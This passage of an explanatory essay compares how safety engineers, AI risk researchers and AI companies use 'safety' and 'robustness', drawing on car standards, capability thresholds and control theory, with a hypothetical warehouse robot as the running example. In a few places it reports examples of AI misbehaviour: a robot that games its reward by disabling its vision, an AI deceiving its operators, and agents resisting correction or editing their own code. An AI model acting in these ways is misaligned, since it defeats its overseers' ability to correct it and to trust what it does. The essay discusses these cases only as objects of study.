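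This is a SOTIF problem because nothing malfunctioned. The camera delivered its images, the software ran as written, and the brakes achieved their rated 3 m/s². If an electronic fault had delayed the brake command by the same 0.6 seconds, the worker would have had the same bruise, but the accident would have been a failure of functional safety. The safety filter from the previous section would not have helped in the first case, because it can't keep a distance from a person the software has not yet recognised.

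ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply only to road vehicles, so the maker of a warehouse robot would have to use machinery standards and IEC 61508, but the car industry's categories are a convenient way to sort what can go wrong.

| What goes wrong with the robot | How a car safety engineer would classify it |
|---|---|
| An electronic fault delays the brake command | Functional safety (ISO 26262) |
| Working vision software is slow to recognise a crouching person | SOTIF, performance insufficiency (ISO 21448) |
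| The specification covers only people who stand still | SOTIF, insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) |
| Staff hang bags on the sensor mast and block its view | SOTIF, foreseeable misuse (ISO 21448) |
| An intruder changes the robot's map | Cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434) |
| A brake disc cracks | Mechanical engineering and maintenance |

The cracked brake that invalidated the control theorist's proof in the first section is also only marginally within the scope of functional safety. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems, though it gives engineers a framework for considering mechanical ones.

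### Severity, exposure and controllability

After listing hazards, engineers decide how much effort each one requires. IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective function may fail. At SIL 3, a function in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. An ASIL depends on three variables, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains.

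| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
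| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not the probability of the failure itself. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

In an NHTSA example, a car travelling at between 100 and 130 km/h on a divided highway leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle because its lane centring steers too little. The crash could be fatal, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. The driver has stopped paying attention and can't take over in time, so controllability is C3. The standard's table gives ASIL D for this combination.

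In the ISO 26262 table that NHTSA reproduces, the ASIL for classes 1 and above depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are rated "quality management", which means that ordinary good practice is enough. The lane centring case scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. If the driver were alert and could simply steer back, controllability would be C1 and the total of 8 would give ASIL B, the level NHTSA assigned to this hazard for cars whose drivers stay engaged.

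A hazard can therefore have a low level even when the possible injury is severe. A fatal but very rare and easily avoided accident scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and gets no ASIL. Engineers rate each hazard in particular situations and must assign it the highest level they find. "ASIL D", often misread as "very safe", means that a failure would be very dangerous, so the standard's strictest requirements apply.

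Controllability is much less useful as a variable when there is no driver. NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability in highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel, and it assumed C3 throughout. Controllability is more useful for the warehouse robot, because people around it can often step aside. By analogy, a collision that bruises somebody (S1), in an aisle where people work all day (E4), with a robot that most of them can avoid (C2), scores 7, which is ASIL A. If the robot can pin a worker against a wall and break a leg, S2, E4 and C3 add up to 9, which is ASIL C.

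### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, whose work at MIT produced STPA, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither safety nor reliability guarantees the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety depends on how the whole system behaves, including the people in it.

One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most probable explanation was that the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. The sensors had picked up a real jolt, and the software followed its requirements, which did not include ignoring that signal during the descent.

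The lane centring system studied in NHTSA's report switches itself off when it detects that the driver is not paying attention. A system that does this every time is perfectly reliable, but it can leave a car on a highway with nobody steering.

An unreliable system can be safe, and making it more reliable could even make it more dangerous. Suppose the warehouse robot has a poor-quality bumper switch whose false alarms halt it 20 times a shift. The robot misses most of its deliveries, but nobody gets hurt. If staff tape over the switch to stop the false alarms, the robot will complete its deliveries but will no longer stop when it touches someone.

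### Safe states

In ISO 26262, a "safe state" is a way of operating after a failure that keeps the risk reasonable, according to *Safe state* (2025) in the CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary for automated transport. This differs from a state in the control theorist's safe set. A robot travelling at full speed down an empty aisle is inside its safe set, but an engineer would not normally choose full speed as the fallback after a fault.

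A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when something breaks. ISO 26262 gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to its safe state. However, if both sensors fail in the same way, their readings still match and the system misses the fault. The warehouse robot could similarly compare two distance sensors and stop when their readings differ, but dust that blocks one sensor may well block both.

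Stopping is a good fallback for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a poor one for a car in the fast lane of a highway and impossible for an aircraft in flight. Cars and aircraft therefore need to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault at least long enough to reach somewhere safe. NHTSA describes one arrangement in which a car whose power steering has failed could stay in its lane by braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other.

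Humanoid robots make the problem harder, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and may fall on somebody if an emergency stop cuts the power. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main standard for industrial robots, is written for fixed or wheeled machines, where cutting the power is usually safe. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

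In ISO 21448, the counterpart of the safe state for automated driving is the "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip. A car may need to reach this state even when nothing has failed, for example when it leaves its operational design domain, the specific conditions under which it is designed to function. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". The warehouse robot's domain might be a dry, level floor, normal lighting, loads of up to 200 kg and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. If a worker sends it across a wet loading yard, this would be direct misuse under ISO's car standard, even if the robot cannot detect the yard and refuse to go.

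### "AI safety" for machines with learned parts

In this industry, "AI safety" usually means showing that the learned parts of a vehicle or machine with a known purpose do not create an unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope, but older methods do not transfer easily to neural networks. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a written requirement, whereas a network that recognises pedestrians learns from examples, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

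ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to matters such as the choice of training data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report on AI and functional safety more generally. It distinguishes AI systems that perform a protective function from those that run equipment while a conventional protective function monitors them. The warehouse robot's driving policy with a safety filter is an example of the second kind. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision and requires the maker to present a safety case.

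The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Under the Act as adopted, such a component counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under existing product law, and the obligations were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. The Act leaves cars mostly to the separate law on vehicle approval.

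Its wording raises the question that led to ISO 21448. In the story of the crouching worker, the vision software did what its training had made it do. By the car industry's definitions it did not malfunction, but it did endanger someone.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the industry's definition of safety needs to change. They object that current standards concentrate on reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have already identified, and still assume a human supervisor. A vehicle with no driver has to notice for itself when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, and it must obey legal and ethical constraints that a low accident rate doesn't capture. Koopman's 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety* covers the engineering of AI in physical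 machines more generally. AI risk researchers and AI companies use "safety" much more broadly, to include outcomes that no product standard covers.

### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed the permit of the taxi company Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, Brian Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Motor1). According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo answered that the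 incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a much lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles overall against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

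Both sides can be right, because Waymo counts harm and the DMV objected to a hazard. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so a car that drives through a closed work area without touching anything adds nothing to the total. But if road crews are working behind the barriers, the car puts them in a hazardous situation whether or not it hits anyone. The absence of injuries is relevant to the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that there was no hazard.

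The 82% figure is also weak evidence about the roads in question, because the human crash rates behind it exclude freeways, according to Waymo's account of the method. Waymo explains on the same page that crash statistics show a benefit compared with human driving, but that it decides whether a new version of its system is "safe enough" through a separate process, which includes a safety case with evidence for the absence of unreasonable risk.

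The two senses of "safe" also resemble two from the previous section. A lower crash rate than human drivers is safety relative to a baseline, averaged over many trips. A ban on entering closed lanes is closer to a safe set, since each entry is a violation regardless of the other trips.

If the cars' sensors and computers were working as built, a safety engineer would classify the entries into closures as a SOTIF problem, with the closure as the triggering condition. To fix it, the cars must be able to recognise a closure whether or not their operational design domain includes freeways with roadworks. If it does, they must then drive around the closure. If it doesn't, they must treat the closure as the limit of the domain and reach a minimal risk condition somewhere other than a live traffic lane. The cars seem to have lacked the ability to recognise closures, which Koopman and Widen say a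 driverless vehicle cannot do without.

ISO 21448 does not specify which kind of evidence should take precedence. Its example acceptance criteria include an accident rate derived from traffic statistics, which would suit Waymo's argument, and limits on what counts as hazardous behaviour, which would suit the DMV's.

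## Safety in AI risk research and AI companies

AI risk researchers began with existential risk, which no product standard covers. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the first formal work on existential safety to the 2000s, when researchers started to use decision theory to reason about AI systems that did not exist yet. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), the main aim of what became known as AI safety was to keep such systems beneficial to humanity. Krueger argues that the field widened the term to gain legitimacy, by including problems such as self-driving car crashes, and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) as an example.

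### Accidents in an office

Amodei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or OpenAI, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when developers give a machine learning system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. They noted that public discussions often call reducing this risk "AI safety". They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but treated it as separate. They illustrated their five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

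| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out something that matters | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective every time costs too much | It can't ask about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone |
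| Safe exploration | Trying things out causes damage | It puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects pose a problem like that of the warehouse robot that blocks a fire exit without leaving its safe set. A designer can penalise a robot for knocking over one vase but can't list every object in advance, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the surroundings. The simplest version measures how much the surroundings differ from their starting state. A robot with this penalty would also resist changes made by people, and it might try to stop warehouse staff from restocking the shelves. A better version compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define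 for a robot already holding a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot for having influence, measured by empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's choice of actions carries about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could also give the robot a reason to break a vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later.

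The 2016 paper supports Krueger's account only in part. Amodei and colleagues set aside the scenario of a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal and presented safety as a matter of accidents on any scale. But their introduction mentions self-driving cars only in a list of areas where machine learning had made rapid progress. They said they chose everyday problems because extreme scenarios lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. Researchers seeking legitimacy would be unlikely to say so in print, so this doesn't refute Krueger's claim about their motive, but the evidence for that claim is Krueger's own testimony. Amodei and colleagues also expected the same problems to become more important as AI grew more capable, so they had not dropped the older concern.

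### Existential safety

Four years later, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) did use self-driving cars the way Krueger remembers, as an example of an ordinary safety problem, because the cars put individual lives at risk. They thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity as a whole, and called preventing that larger threat "existential safety". They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad.

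In a post from the same year, Critch defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. Critch treated it as an extreme special case of AI safety, and argued in an interview that using "AI safety" without a qualifier confuses both people who work on near-term problems and people who work on extinction.

Critch and Krueger thought that methods for making cars safe could help with existential safety if they still worked on much more powerful systems, but could otherwise create a false sense of security. The warehouse robot's braking filter, for example, depends on a distance that a sensor can measure, and there is no obvious equivalent measurement for an AI system that might deceive its operators. Critch and Krueger also expected that some problems not usually called safety, such as fairness and accountability, could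 become matters of existential safety if AI systems gained enough influence over society.

The term "AI existential safety" has only partly reversed the broadening of "AI safety". Krueger reports that Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the British institute, used the term "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". Krueger also says many people now use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, although the term still covers much else.

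### Refusals and capability thresholds

AI companies use "safety" partly to mean harmlessness, a language model's disposition to refuse or avoid harmful output. As *What Is AI Safety?* explains, testers check whether a model will produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Developers remove such material from the training data, train the model on people's preferences among answers, and screen requests and replies with separate filters. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, as would a robot that avoided collisions by never moving.

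Companies also ask what a model could help somebody do if it didn't refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing such risks in 2025. These plans rest on if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company must add specified safeguards. The table gives four of the plans compared in that report.

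| Company | Risks covered | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so safeguards are compulsory. Critical: could open unprecedented new routes, so development halts until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under assessment | ASL-2: early signs of dangerous capabilities. ASL-3: substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, with stricter rules on deployment, security or both |
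| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks | Moderate: release with safeguards. High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Five scores, the highest of which requires approval by an independent committee |

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In 2025 several developers announced that a model had triggered an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they strengthened its safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 as one example.

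A system card can therefore describe a model as potentially dangerous and still support its release, on the grounds that the safeguards prevent users from accessing the dangerous capability. A high capability level, like ASIL D in the car industry, indicates how much protection is necessary. But an ASIL applies to one hazard in particular driving situations, whereas a capability level applies to a whole model, regardless of who uses it or why.

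Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. This measures safety relative to a baseline, so the acceptable level of danger can rise whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues also find no established pre-release check on a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. In safety engineering, by contrast, an engineer has to persuade an independent assessor that a system is acceptably safe.

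### From safety to security

The British government's AI Safety Institute originally had a broad remit. Fearnley and Habli quote its early list of safety-relevant properties, which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and a system's influence on democracy. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Krueger links the rebranding to political attacks on the word "safety".

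Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety, a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, from AI security, its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that changes on its way from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might corrupt the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect the error. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

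The same holds if a speed command reaches the warehouse robot as 5 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. The people in the aisle are in the same danger whether radio interference or an intruder changed the number, but a checksum protects them only from interference.

These definitions don't clearly cover misuse by an authorised user. Suppose an employee tells the robot to take solvent to somebody who plans to poison a colleague. The employee intends the harm, so it is unintended only if the word refers to the developer's intentions. Nobody has attacked the robot's data, algorithms or operations either. Many of the companies' capability thresholds concern such cases, in which a model does what its user asks. Bengio and colleagues include malicious use under safety and reserve security for matters such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code.

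### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the tendency of words about harm to cover more over time. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, including acts that were neither repeated nor intentional. Fearnley and Habli argue that the same has happened to "safety" in AI.

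In AI, "safety" now covers more kinds of harm than it does in safety engineering, including human extinction and systemic injustice, such as discrimination and damage to democratic institutions. For example, a British government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The term has also expanded to include less severe harms to emotional wellbeing. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury such as trauma, but researchers now propose safety tests for offensive language and for a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change largely to the technology, because chatbots, unlike older machines, can hold personal conversations with vast numbers of people.

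They find benefits in the wider meaning. It encourages people who assess risk to look beyond the model to its users and the surrounding institutions, and to ask how different harms affect each other. It can also improve safety cases, because once "safe" means more than "free from physical injury", developers have to state which harms they considered, why those harms matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

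The problems they report are mostly confusion and conflict. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the declaration from the Bletchley summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs. The association of extinction risk with movements such as effective altruism has put off other researchers. Companies can also present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

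Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion is good overall, and ask researchers and policymakers to be explicit about which conception they are using.

In Fearnley and Habli's account, whether extinction risk is a late addition to the meaning of "safety" depends on the starting point. It is a late addition if the history starts with engineering standards, but among AI risk researchers, as Krueger describes, extinction came first and ordinary accidents were added later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their comparison partly reflects a change of context, from safety in general to AI safety, as well as a change over time.

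### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition of AI safety. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which restricts the field mainly to disasters caused by future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", which makes it a branch of safety engineering. They argue that a good definition should explain what recognised AI safety projects have in common and should help reduce harm.

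They begin their case against the Engineering Conception by asking how it differs from the Safety Conception. The two are the same if the Engineering Conception means only that AI safety, like safety engineering, tries to reduce harm. To differ, it must require AI safety research to use the distinctive methods of safety engineering.

This requirement fails their test of explaining the field because it excludes work that almost everyone counts as AI safety. Their examples include philosophical arguments that intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, conceptual work on alignment, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

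To test how well each definition would reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The engineering community gives low priority to projects outside engineering, however much harm they might prevent, and leaves experts on them out of policy discussions. An AI company could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring theoretical or social research relevant to safety. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from AI systems that pursue goals autonomously.

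The argument is strongest against a narrow view of engineering. Leveson includes political processes, the legal system, and the certification and licensing of critical systems in system safety. On that view, a licensing scheme for AI models is not a counterexample, although the philosophical work still is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recognise that many writers want only to apply lessons from safety engineering to AI. Their argument does not apply to this weaker claim.

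Their comparison of the three communities is also bound to favour their own definition, because they stipulate that the community organised around it ranks projects by expected reduction in harm. Real funders don't have such a ranking, and requiring established methods might protect them from bad guesses.

They object to the Catastrophic Conception on the grounds that most technical work in AI safety is done on present systems and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

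### What peer-reviewed research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what researchers publish under these headings. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that also contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term from the life cycle of a system, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383 papers, or about 14%. They excluded papers that gave no clear reason for needing safe AI algorithms or applied only to one narrow use.

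The terms in the titles and abstracts fell into four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, the reliability of classifiers, and attacks on neural networks. Of the eight risk categories, noisy or unusual data was the most common and undesirable behaviour the least. The representative papers on undesirable behaviour are about whether an AI agent would accept correction and what would happen if it could modify its own code. These questions are the closest to what AI risk researchers worry about.

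Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They think defining it by extinction risk shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures.

The review is good evidence that a large body of such work exists, but weaker evidence of proportions, because a search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data and much AI risk research appears outside the databases searched. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it missed the later growth in research.

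### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on safety engineering to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*. The report defined an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and its definition of a system included models, user interfaces and filters but not users. Dobbe objects that safety depends on how people, organisations and software behave together, so nobody can establish it by examining a model's answers.

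Dobbe applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. A highly accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if somebody uses it to persecute a group. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also objects to calling malfunctions that developers could foresee "unintended harm", because the phrase shifts responsibility onto users who cannot detect the fault. The same objection applies to Lin and colleagues' definition of safety, which relies on the word "unintended".

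Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because engineers derive safety requirements from a particular setting and a model meant for every setting doesn't have one. Dobbe would prefer simpler, specialised systems for many critical uses. An AI company could answer that some dangers, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, are much the same in any setting, so limits on the model itself are still worthwhile. This would justify refusals and capability thresholds, but it would not show that the model is safe to use in a particular setting, such as a warehouse.

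*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar criticism after examining past disasters in other technologies. It argues that most AI safety work either improves the reliability or performance of components or consists of risk-reduction rituals that nobody has shown to work.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* partly addresses Dobbe's criticism. Its glossary defines safety as being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This definition no longer focuses on outputs, and reliability is defined separately. The report also describes STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, and lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. But it still defines a "system" as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. It also has a narrower scope than the first edition, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental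 damage to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The new definition mentions the likelihood of harm but not its severity, although the same glossary defines risk by both. The warehouse robot that breaks one wrist in 2,000 trips is unlikely to cause harm on any given trip. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing AI systems together with the organisations that deploy them, but reports that such audits are still uncommon.

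### A crushed hand and a harmful errand

Suppose the warehouse robot's language model refuses every harmful instruction its testers can think of and falls far below every company's capability thresholds. A worker makes a harmless request, asking the robot to put the blue crate on packing table 4. The camera misses the worker's hand resting on the table, and the crate crushes two fingers.

Now suppose the robot has excellent cameras and brakes and never touches anyone, but its language model accepts the employee's instruction to take solvent to the would-be poisoner. The robot drives down the aisle at walking pace, gives way to two people, stops at a safe distance and holds out the bottle.

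## Robustness

The robot that delivers solvent to the would-be poisoner copes well with crowded aisles and changing loads, so many engineers would call it robust. A full claim of robustness specifies a system, a property that the system keeps, and the range of changes under which it keeps that property. "The braking controller stays stable with any load up to 200 kg" includes all three. "The robot is robust" includes only the system, and each community fills in the other two parts differently.

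| Who is speaking | System | What stays the same | Under which changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theorist | A controller and the machine it steers | Stability | Every version of the machine in a stated set |
| Safe RL researcher | A policy | A good average return | Every plausible set of odds for what happens next |
| Safety engineer | A component or product | Correct operation | Bad inputs, heat, vibration and similar stress |
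| Machine learning researcher | A trained network | Correct answers | Small hostile changes to an input, or unfamiliar conditions |
| AI risk researcher | An agent | Its competence, or its goal | Situations unlike those in training |

### One controller for many carts

Suppose the warehouse robot has to reverse at 1 m/s with a cart in tow. As anyone who has backed up a trailer knows, a cart that is slightly out of line swings further out. Let x be the angle between the robot and the cart, and u the rate at which the robot turns to correct it. For small angles,

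dx/dt = ax + u

where a is the reversing speed divided by the distance from the hitch to the cart's axle. If that distance is anywhere from 2 m down to 0.67 m, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Shorter carts swing out faster.

The robot has no information about which cart it is towing, so it uses one rule, u = −2x, for all of them. Then dx/dt = (a − 2)x, so an initial angle x₀ changes as x₀e^((a−2)t). The angle shrinks whenever a is less than 2, which is true for every cart in the range. Starting from 5°, it falls to about 0.06° in three seconds with the longest cart and to 1.1° with the shortest.

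If the cart has only 0.4 m between hitch and axle, then a = 2.5, and the angle grows from 5° to about 22° in the same three seconds, so the cart is heading toward a jackknife. The controller is still robust in the sense claimed, because the claim covered only values of a between 0.5 and 1.5. *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need*, a 2026 control theory paper, likewise defines a feedback loop as robustly stable "with respect to" a set of uncertain components if it is stable with every one of them. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, also requires stability for all the models in a defined family.

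Robustness depends on the property required as well as the set of permitted carts. With the shortest permitted cart, the angle takes 1.4 seconds to halve. If the warehouse needs it to halve within one second, the controller has robust stability but not robust performance.

A stronger rule, such as u = −20x, would handle the 0.4 m cart easily. But it would also turn the robot at 20° per second in response to a 1° error in the angle sensor, and delays in the motors could then make the robot swing from side to side. Control theorists therefore choose the set of carts the rule must handle carefully, because allowing for carts that nobody uses makes the robot perform worse with ordinary ones.

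### Optimal without a margin

Control theorists became preoccupied with robustness partly because optimal controllers turned out to lack it. A controller that minimises an average cost is guaranteed to tolerate errors of up to roughly a factor of two in the strength of its motors, provided it can measure everything it needs directly. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed by counterexample that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements.

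Let m be the actual strength of the motors divided by the strength that the designer assumed, so that m = 1 if the model is right. In Doyle's example the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

f grows as the designer penalises errors more heavily, and d grows with the amount of random disturbance the designer assumes. If df = 100, motors just over 1% stronger than expected make the system unstable. If df = 10,000, just over 0.01% is enough. Since d and f can be as large as the designer likes, no margin holds for all such controllers. Engineers had often increased d and f in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

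*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works through a numerical version in which the optimal controller fails if its gain (the overall strength of its response) rises by 0.07% or falls by 2%. By comparison, the cart controller above stays stable with the shortest permitted cart even after losing a quarter of its turning strength.

The problem still comes up in practice. Each detector of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, has more than 300 controllers that hold its parts in position, and their noise can hide faint signals. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated the least noise that a controller for one mirror angle could add. The optimal designs were so close to instability that a small numerical error or change in the instrument could make them unstable. The researchers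 then added a limit from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that bounds the worst response to disturbances, and looked for the controller that added the least noise within that limit.

### The worst plausible warehouse

In reinforcement learning, a policy's expected return depends on the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which developers usually have to estimate. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with a set of possible transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, which is reinforcement learning's version of the stated set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust return as its expected return under the least favourable member of the uncertainty set.

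In an invented example, the warehouse robot can take a short route across a damp floor or a long dry one. After time penalties, a delivery scores 7 points by the short route and 5 by the long one, and slipping on the damp floor subtracts 20 points. If the chance of slipping is 5%, the short route averages 7 − 1 = 6 points and is the better choice. If the developer knows only that the chance is between 2% and 15%, the short route's robust return is its average at 15%, which is 7 − 3 = 4 points, so the robot should take the long route.

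The robust return assumes the worst odds in the set and then averages over luck, so it is milder than the worst-case criterion discussed earlier, which assumes the worst luck on every trip. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the standard step-by-step way of solving such problems works in general only if the set lets the odds in each state vary independently of those in other states. The calculation therefore allows every corner of the warehouse to be at its slipperiest at once, which tends to make the resulting policy overcautious.

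*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes the uncertainty set as "a safety region around our estimation", which is confusing after the previous sections because the set has nothing to do with protecting people from harm.

### Small hostile changes

Machine learning researchers often use "robust" for a network whose answer doesn't change when somebody tampers slightly with its input. They measure this with the worst-case loss in a ball around the input:

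max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is an input such as a camera image, y is the correct answer, f is the network, and L is the loss, which is larger for worse answers. δ is the attacker's change to x, and ε limits its size. The ball contains every input the attacker can produce within this limit. A network is robust at x if its answer is correct for every input in the ball.

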